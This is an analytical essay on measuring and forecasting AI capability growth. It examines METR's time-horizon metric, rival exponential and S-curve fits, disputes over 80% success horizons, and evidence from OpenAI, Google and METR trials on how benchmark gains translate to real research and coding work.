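Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis doubts that doubling the horizon means doubling capability. He found that the logarithm of a model's horizon is nearly linear in its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completes. Each additional 6 percentage points doubles the horizon. Item response theory predicts this when every model attempts the same tasks, because the number of successes then almost determines the ability estimate. A model that completes 70% of the tasks has about ten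 times the horizon of one that completes 50%, but few people would call a programmer with the higher score ten times as good.

METR's time horizon estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, this update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the index, the score rose 5 points with this update, compared with 24 points from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

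The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and Lewis notes that on the 80% horizon the update is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any quantity that keeps doubling will produce such comparisons, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. The world's computing power has grown this way, and nobody considers it absurd to say so. The example is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of a model's general capability, but it doesn't give us reason to doubt that the horizon more than doubled.

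Impressions don't settle which scale is better, either. Lewis quotes Ho and colleagues' finding that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. In minutes of time horizon, Lewis puts the later step at about 30 times the earlier one. Ho and colleagues suggested that people noticed the later step less because OpenAI had released several models in between, or that their own estimates for the early models were poor. Lewis instead explains the mismatch by arguing that distances between scores were never meaningful.

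He also suggests that horizons might grow exponentially even if capability does not, because the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder. An adult can recall the answer to a multiplication problem in a second, but might need weeks of study to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Psychologists who model response times commonly make a similar assumption. AI could then improve by equal steps of difficulty while the length of the tasks it can do, measured in human time, keeps doubling. But Lewis accepts that the numbers fit the opposite reading just as well, in which time is the natural measure of ability and people's intuitions compress it, much as hearing compresses loudness.

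### What caused the speed-up of 2024?

Whether progress has sped up also depends on the scale, because a speed-up is a claim about distances. Epoch found that its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch links both changes to reasoning models, although the first came five months before OpenAI released one.

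Lewis suspects that new tests may have produced the change. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. If such tests make up a growing share of the index, it gradually becomes a measure of those skills, and models trained for them appear to pull ahead. The new benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Lewis calculated that their slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The formula is meant to correct for this, but it does so only if its assumptions about the curves are right.

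METR's tasks could have the same problem. The easiest quarter are mostly very short steps, and most of the rest are longer pieces of work. Since small gains in accuracy per step add up to large gains over a long task, the longer tasks may separate models more sharply. Progress would then appear to speed up when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis found that growth did speed up at about that point.

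If he is right, the two measures don't independently confirm each other. Both could have sped up because researchers started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

Epoch AI had looked for the speed-up elsewhere four months before the essay. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures, fitting each curve to earlier data and testing how well it predicted later results.

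| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | yes |
| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | yes |
| Index built from several mathematics benchmarks | yes |
| Index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark | no |

On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. More frequent releases could have made progress look faster, so Epoch repeated the analysis with several ways of choosing and spacing the data points. It reached the same broad conclusions.

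These checks make it less likely that the speed-up comes from one badly built index, but they don't rule out Lewis's explanation. He found that only one benchmark in the mathematics index dated from before 2024, and its slope was 30–40% lower than the others'. He also cites the fact that no speed-up was detected on WeirdML, a single benchmark whose mix of tests could not shift. Epoch explains that result differently. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

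Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really be better at separating models, in which case the formula correctly adjusts for the difference. Older benchmarks may also look worse at separating models simply because most of the models tested on them score near the top.

Progress in mathematics and programming seems more likely than not to have really sped up, since developers introduced a new training method around the time of the apparent speed-up, and it worked well on those subjects. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. The evidence for a general speed-up is weak, as Epoch acknowledges. The three measures that showed a speed-up consist largely of verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check automatically, and which especially suit this kind of training.

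### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

Lewis's doubts about human time are partly a matter of interpretation, but statisticians can test how time relates to difficulty for AI. Fithian and Drew Nguyen did so in their analysis that found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. They estimated each task's difficulty from its length, its family of similar tasks, and which of 26 models succeeded at it. They then fitted their curve, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. For tasks left out of the fit, their method predicted success better than METR's straight-line assumption on all 12 measures they tried.

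The curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time axis, except in the flat stretch. There, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at a task of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal gains.

This mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. The new estimates for the strongest models are almost the same as those from the straight-line method. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, which comes from the results rather than from their formula or METR's.

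One of their findings unexpectedly supports METR's chart. Their method gives each model an ability score on a scale with no unit, like the one in the Rasch model. When they rescaled these scores to match METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's figures (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than the researchers' own improved time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on its tasks better than it measures the task lengths on its axis. The match also makes it unlikely that the flat stretch caused the 2024 speed-up, though the choice of tasks still could have.

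Nobody knows how task length converts to difficulty for AI beyond about 30 hours of human work, because METR's suite had no longer tasks. The forecast of a 17-week horizon assumes that difficulty neither levels off again nor rises steeply. If one-month and four-month tasks turn out to be equally hard for AI, models could reach that horizon soon after they reach one month. If difficulty rises more steeply than the forecast assumes, they could take much longer, even if their ability keeps improving at the same rate.

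### Why keep time as the unit?

Time has practical advantages that no index of benchmark scores can match. The most important is that it comes from outside the AI results. A task that takes a skilled person eight hours still takes eight hours after a new model comes out, while an index score can change whenever Epoch adds new results. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, scored 154.0 in one edition of the ECI and 153.1 in a later one. (METR's estimates of horizons also change when it changes its tasks, but the unit stays the same.)

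A forecast stated in task length is also easier to check. If a forecaster predicts that models will complete half of all 40-hour software tasks by a certain date, other people can collect such tasks and test the prediction. They can also check a prediction that the index will reach 200, but they can't tell from it what the models will be able to do. Ho and colleagues converted their forecast into weeks for this reason. Employers also pay for much work by the hour, so a task's length is at least loosely connected to its economic value.

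All of this requires longer tasks to be harder for AI in a reasonably consistent way, but it doesn't require time to be an interval scale of capability. Longer tasks are consistently harder in METR's software set, apart from the flat stretch. The link between length and difficulty can be much weaker in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time poorly predicted AI success on questions about videos, and they think the best yardstick for robots may not be human time.

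Human completion time also works reasonably well as a scale outside METR's own tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found it a useful and robust way to summarise results. But the paper notes that the horizons depend on the kind of problem and on whose times are used as the human baseline, so a forecast in hours needs to specify both.

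## Exponential or S-curve: rival fits to the same data

A forecaster who accepts METR's time horizon as a measure still has to choose a curve. In 2026, several people fitted different curves to METR's results and concluded that growth was already levelling off, that it was steady, or that it might be speeding up. The curves nearly match on past data, because an S-curve looks exponential in its early part, but their forecasts differ by years. Later results have ruled out the earliest predicted plateau but haven't settled whether growth is exponential or faster.

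### A turning point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The horizons were estimated from METR's original 170 tasks. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so the fit predicts smaller and smaller gains after that date. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve, but reported an inflection point far in the future.

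Ge and colleagues judged each curve by its average squared error across the models, which was 27 for the logistic and 340 for METR's exponential. The units must be square minutes, since no horizon was longer than a few hours, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

This way of scoring gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. If a curve puts GPT-2's horizon at one minute when it was really two seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 30, but its squared error is less than 1. A curve that is just 10% too high for GPT-5, whose horizon was then 137 minutes, has a squared error of 188. With logarithms, the 30-fold error counts over a thousand times as much as the 10% one.

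METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so scoring it by its error in minutes puts it at a disadvantage. Logarithms also suit these data better, because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to the horizon. A curve that passes within five minutes of the newest points is probably fitting some of their noise.

The logistic curve has a ceiling at twice the height of its inflection point, so it can be tested against later models. Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but it can be estimated roughly from METR's figures at the time. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists these as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 110 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025). A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, which puts the ceiling at about 205 minutes. Using the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues give for o3 would raise it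 to 220.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | at least 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 h | about 12 |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 comes from the same set of tasks as the curve, and METR had published it by mid-January 2026, several weeks before Ge and colleagues' preprint. The 15 models in the preprint did not include Opus 4.5. One estimate above the ceiling could be an error, but every later leader in the table has been further above the ceiling.

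The other three estimates come from newer tasks. METR (2026) reports that horizons on its January task list generally lie within the old confidence intervals, though GPT-5's rose by about half. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at a little over five hours. That roughly matches the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6 but is far below the figures for Mythos Preview and Astra. METR's original exponential was also too low for Astra, by a factor of about four.

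### S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex formula, with an explanation of why growth had looked exponential. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R),

where B is the ability of the base model, R is the contribution of reasoning training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow their own logistic curve over time, and R counts only for reasoning models. The parts multiply because reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better. Fitted to METR's data, base ability had its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The inflection point for reasoning was 6 June 2026.

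A theorem in the paper shows how several S-curves can combine to look like one exponential. It concerns a simpler formula that multiplies logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. If each of three such curves doubles every year until it levels off, their product grows eightfold a year at first, fourfold after the first curve levels off, then twofold, and finally stops growing. Growth can therefore continue long after the first technology stops improving, even though every technology has a limit.

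In this simple version, growth slows each time a part levels off, but METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024. The theorem alone doesn't explain this speedup, though the two-part formula can allow for it because reasoning arrives late.

The two-part formula had an average squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Replacing its logistic curves with exponentials raised the error to 2,875, which Ge and colleagues took as evidence that S-shaped growth was more plausible. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the exponential version reduces to METR's own curve when γ₂ is close to zero, so its shape can't explain the larger error. The researchers had fitted both versions to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, and measured the error in minutes only afterwards.

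This formula needs a separate test from the single logistic because its forecasts stay close to METR's original trend until about 3 July 2026. Earlier results can't show whether the formula or METR's trend is better, and both forecasts were too low for Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is the first model whose result can help distinguish them.

A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. In the formula, reasoning was at its inflection point by June 2026 and base ability was past its own, so the horizon could never reach four times its June value. Extrapolating METR's original trend from o3's 110 minutes gives a horizon of about seven and a half hours for that month. The formula's ceiling is therefore below 30 hours, and probably closer to 15, because base ability should have had little growth left. Astra's estimate of about 40 hours is above both figures.

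Their forecast of a plateau has therefore probably failed too, but a later plateau remains possible. Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they left it to other experts to say whether such a breakthrough was likely. A defender of the formula could say that developers found one in 2026. That claim is hard to refute because the formula doesn't define a breakthrough, a weakness it shares with Kurzweil's law.

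The researchers acknowledged most of these problems. They had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them and hadn't validated the assumption that the two parts multiply. Their formulas also had more parameters than METR's, and they described the comparison of errors as unfair. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. A later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although in the abstract they still disclaim any rigorous forecast and call for better ways of evaluating forecasts.

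The blog post *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown but gives a more specific cause. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once it is a large part. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute slowed for a similar reason. In November 2026, Faisal reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold a year, so there was no sign of the slowdown by then.

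### Four shapes that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tests the rival shapes most directly. It fits an item response model and the trend over time together. METR's formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, while this model lets their difficulty vary.

The author fitted four shapes to the growth of ability. A straight line means that horizons double at a constant rate, while a quadratic curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law can curve upward or downward, and the fourth shape levels off at a ceiling. All four predicted left-out results about equally well. But the test left out individual results rather than the newest models, so it can't show which shape extrapolates best.

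| Shape | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| With a ceiling | almost never | almost never | – |

(The author chose 125 years because a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, had used it as a threshold for automated coding.)

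Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. On the straight line, each doubling takes 4.3 months, so all of them take 46 months. On the quadratic curve, they take 25 months. This large difference comes from a slight bend in the curve, which the data neither require nor rule out.

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The fit returned almost exactly the range of dates the author had assumed, so METR's results contained no information about the date. The power-law fit did not support slower-than-exponential growth, but the curve with a ceiling fitted as well as the others, so the power-law result isn't strong evidence against a plateau.

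A member of METR's staff replied that the older results, which go back to GPT-2, would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When the author added those results, the scores were still too close to show which shape fit best. None of the shapes fit the change of pace in 2024 well.

Astra also provides a rough check here. The straight line doubles every 4.3 months and reaches one month in September 2028, so its horizon in September 2026 is about 48 times shorter. If a month means METR's 167 working hours, that is 3.5 hours, less than Opus 4.5 had already reached. The author therefore probably meant calendar months of about 730 hours, which gives 15 hours. Astra's 40 hours is well above that, which favours the accelerating shapes. But one rounded estimate from new tasks can't establish a curve, and 40 hours is still far below the one-month horizon that the fourth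 shape almost never reaches.

### The dispute over 80% success

The same post claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on what 80% success means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of attempts at a one-hour task of average difficulty. It might then succeed on 99% of attempts at an easier one-hour task and 17% at one that is harder by the same amount in log-odds. Its average over the three tasks is 65%, so its 80% horizon is one hour for a task of average difficulty but shorter for a task picked at random. At 50% the two horizons are equal, because the easier task raises the average by as much as the harder one lowers it.

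For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the author calculated 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. A user who gives a model a random task needs the figure for random tasks.

A METR staff member disagreed that METR measures typical tasks. METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of each length, including hard tasks, so its result should be closer to the random-task horizon. For the newest model in the original post, probably Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while the post's two methods gave about 110 and 5 minutes.

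A statistician who works with METR had also tried to estimate the random-task horizon with a similar model, but his results were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the author's estimates were so short because of tasks that nobody had timed. Noise in the guessed human times for such tasks makes tasks of the same "length" look more varied than they are. The author accepted that METR's method doesn't measure typical tasks, and concluded that estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

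Using random tasks instead of typical ones changes the projected dates less than the horizons. It delays the one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the straight line and 11 months on the quadratic curve.

### A horizon measured against people

Both the 50% and 80% horizons hold AI to a fixed success rate, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. For GPT-5 it was 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. The people's own 50% horizon was only 98 minutes.

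The post found that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. Most of the difference follows from the definition. In log-odds, the success rates of a model and of the people are both straight lines that fall as tasks get longer. They cross at a task length t where

ln t = (β ln h − b ln H) / (β − b),

with β and h as the slope and 50% horizon of the model, and b and H as those of the people. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.58 and the people 0.38. With those slopes, each doubling of h adds 0.58/0.20 = 2.9 doublings to t, so a doubling time of 6.8 months becomes 2.3. The faster trend is therefore mainly the same progress on a more sensitive scale.

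The scale becomes extremely sensitive when the two slopes are close. Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. With these rounded slopes, the formula gives about 460,000 years, but it would give about 490 years if Opus's slope were 0.41.

The result also depends on how hard the people tried. METR considers its human success rates unreliable because it didn't give participants enough incentive to finish long tasks. When the author assumed that people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's human curve implies, Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 36 minutes, slightly less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39 minutes. The author warned readers not to take the enormous figure literally and asked for better human data.

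The post argues that this horizon will follow a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, because models' slopes are catching up with the human slope. Fits to the data from before Opus 4.5 put that date at September 2026 for METR's human results and December 2026 for the stronger ones. Extrapolating the slopes alone gave about 2029. The author admits that the trend in slopes is noisy and that the statistical support for a hyperbola depends on which models the fit includes.

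Another result casts doubt on the catching-up story. Nguyen and Fithian found that one slope shared by all AIs predicted left-out results better than METR's separate slopes for each AI on 11 of 12 measures, which suggests that much of the variation in slope between AIs is noise. If AIs do share a slope steeper than people's, the human-relative horizon will keep growing exponentially as long as METR's does, and won't reach infinity.

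A fixed success rate can be a misleading standard for human-level performance. Extrapolating METR's curve of human success rates to one-month tasks gives about 3%, so it would be odd to require an AI to reach 50% before calling it as capable as those people. The 3% is untested, though, because nobody has measured people on tasks that long in METR's suite.

### Cotra's forecast and the length of a project

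On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Within weeks she considered her forecast much too low, as she explains in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on Planned Obsolescence.

She started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she added a few more because growth might have sped up. Two weeks later, METR published its estimate that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate that would have given about 40 hours.

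Then METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the number literally, because its confidence interval was wide, but the individual results convinced her. The model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon, if anyone could still measure it, would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

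Astra reached her original 80th percentile in September, with almost four months left in the year. If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December. Her first forecast was clearly too low, but her corrected one may be slightly too high.

Cotra also gave a reason why horizons might soon grow faster than exponentially. A one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is almost impossible to share among several people, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour task is somewhat easier to divide. A month-long software project usually splits into pieces that different people can do at the same time, and projects that take years nearly always do. Very few year-long tasks are as hard to divide as fixing a simple bug, though a mathematician's year of work on one conjecture before a breakthrough may be an exception.

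If this is right, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do much longer projects without getting better at any single piece. Some agents would plan and divide the work, and others would do the pieces and keep records. Cotra doubts this would work completely. Workers on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, and it might take two months to divide a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could do far more planning and documentation than human teams do.

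A colleague of hers suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. The two times are similar for METR's existing tasks but diverge for longer projects. Suppose one project would take one person 100 hours or a team 50, and another would take one person 1,000 hours or a team 100. An AI that progresses from the first to the second has doubled its horizon in team time and multiplied it by ten in solo time. Exponential growth in team time would then appear as superexponential growth on METR's chart, which uses solo time.

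Cotra wrote in February that solo time should start to grow superexponentially "about now" if her colleague was right. The doubling time reported in November was about 110 days, compared with METR's January estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks, so the longer doubling time isn't evidence of a slowdown, but there is no sign of the predicted acceleration in them either. It may be too early to tell, because the best horizons have only just reached one working week and the argument mainly concerns projects that take a month or more.

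## From test tasks to real work

All the curves fitted to METR's results describe tasks that a program can grade. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways these tasks differ from ordinary work. Because a program grades them, they rarely involve open-ended problems or value judgements. A model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents, it seldom has to conserve resources, and a single mistake rarely ruins its work. Witkin concludes that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

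In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on the work their own staff give to AI. Models complete far less of this work unaided than expected from METR's chart. It is less clear whether they are also improving at it more slowly, and the rate of improvement matters more for extrapolation.

### What the companies counted

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents work throughout the day. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to step in more than half the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement,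 since the system is meant to work under human direction.

A sequel in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gave success rates.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A job counts as a success if the agent finishes it without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Job lengths are estimates of the effort a person would need, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. The success rates are also estimates and could be too high or too low. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. But an agent can fail because the researcher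 asked for something vague or impossible.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. He estimated that the 80% time horizon inside OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, was about nine minutes.

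Naam compared these figures with the horizons predicted by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. The horizon forecast in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was more than 100 times too long.

### How much of the gap is real?

Naam compared 80% horizons with 80% horizons, so the gap can't come from holding one side to a stricter standard, though its size does depend on the standard used. Fitting METR's logistic formula to OpenAI's two October figures, with each group of jobs placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. METR's new tasks reportedly put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, around 18 times as long. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers may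 have used several models.

Some of the gap comes from whose time the estimates describe. METR times skilled newcomers, who in its own test took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, this difference could explain most or all of an 18-fold gap. It would still leave a two- to sevenfold gap at 80%, where the full gap is 33-fold. Naam allows for a tenfold difference between newcomers and people who know the code, and argues, reasonably, that 33-fold is much more than that.

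A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, performance on real work is about 20 months behind the benchmark. This is consistent with METR's figures. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks, 20 months before OpenAI's agents reached a similar level on real research jobs.

A constant 20-month delay would matter little to a forecast, because the forecaster could move the line to the right and keep its slope. Naam's more serious claim is that the delay is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Google's data can't be used to test this, since they cover only one period.

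### Two answers from four percentages

OpenAI's figures for March and October support either side, depending on whether METR's formula is fitted with a separate slope for each month or one slope for both. The next table shows both fits.

| Fit | Horizon | March | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Separate slopes | 80% | 13 min | 16 min |
| Shared slope | 50% | 37 min | 2 h 30 min |
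| Shared slope | 80% | 7 min | 28 min |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon hardly changes, as Naam says, while the 50% horizon doubles every five months. With a shared slope, both horizons quadruple in seven months, or double every 3.5 months, which is about the rate reported for METR's new chart.

The shared slope reproduces all four of OpenAI's percentages to within two points, so we can't tell from these data which fit is right. Naam's claim could still be correct, but this table can't be used to test it, because an 80% horizon of around a quarter of an hour depends on how agents do on short jobs, and the shortest jobs in the table take two hours.

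Benchmarks can show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in METR's tests with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He is right that it can't show whether a user could trust a model to do a job unsupervised.

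But requests that are impossible as written can shorten an 80% horizon measured on real work. If they make up more than a fifth of the requests at every length, no model can reach 80% on jobs of any length. Even a smaller share would shorten the horizon. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for this reason, and his result depends on the size of the adjustment.

### Do people hand over harder work?

As models improve, researchers may give them harder jobs. OpenAI warned that staff could have changed the mix of tasks they delegate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November post. Sorting jobs by length doesn't control for this, because jobs of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

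Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of routine jobs and 20% of hard ones, and nine in ten of the jobs researchers give it are routine. Its overall success rate is 74%. Six months later it succeeds on 90% of routine jobs and 40% of hard ones, but researchers now trust it more, so half the jobs they give it are hard. Its overall rate has fallen to 65%, although it has become better at both kinds of job.

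The mix could also shift the other way, as researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that work to them. Success rates would then rise faster than ability. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving systems, which run finished models for users. If a tenth of all jobs moved from writing this code to monitoring training runs, the average success rate would rise by more than five points without any improvement in the agents.

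The main advantage of a benchmark is that its fixed tasks avoid this difficulty. OpenAI could combine the two approaches by keeping a sample of real requests from March and giving them to each new model.

### The case for faster progress

Naam acknowledges that METR and the AI Futures Project had both expected some gap between tests and real work. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on jobs from employees than on METR's original tasks. Newsroom America reports disagreement about how to interpret the difference.

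The main evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. After that report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought this change was in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting.

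This doesn't answer Naam's objection. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's finding rests on scores in well-specified tests, and he thinks progress on such tests carries over poorly to real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether it included anything closer to ordinary work. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

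### Useful without being reliable

An agent with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. According to the same Russian report, the median respondent in a survey of 101 research staff would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep access to the best coding agents. An agent that fails half the time can still save effort if its failures are easy to spot and another attempt costs little.

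But heavy use and enthusiasm are weak evidence of productivity. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which developers were wrong about whether AI was helping them. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

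The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Beforehand, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, so the developers can't have produced this result by using it on the harder ones.

The trial was small, and its 95% interval ran from a 2% slowdown to a 39% one. The developers also had little to gain from AI help because they already knew their code thoroughly. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of an hour on METR's tasks at the time, and a forecaster who used that number to predict how much the model would help these developers would have expected a speedup, whereas the trial measured a slowdown.

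METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that some developers had held back work they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The tasks on which AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing, which would make the measured benefit too small. The raw results suggested that developers from the first trial now worked about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

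Many developers had also started running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure. Suppose three tasks would take an hour each by hand, one after another. If the developer runs three agents side by side and each task takes 90 minutes, every task looks 50% slower, but all three are finished in half the time. METR is considering other methods, such as automatic analysis of coding agents' records.

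### More code, fewer extra releases

Another approach is to count what programmers produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Faster coding speeds up only one part of the work, because someone still has to decide what a program should do, review the code, test it and deal with users. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind each release, making it 2.8 times as fast would allow 30% more releases. The calculation doesn't show that a bottleneck was the cause. Programmers may also have used AI to write code that nobody needed, and new programs can take longer than the study's period to find users.

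OpenAI says each contributor now ships several times as much code as in the years before 2025, and that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI cautioned that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more research progress, and that the supply of computing power may increasingly limit how fast experiments can run.

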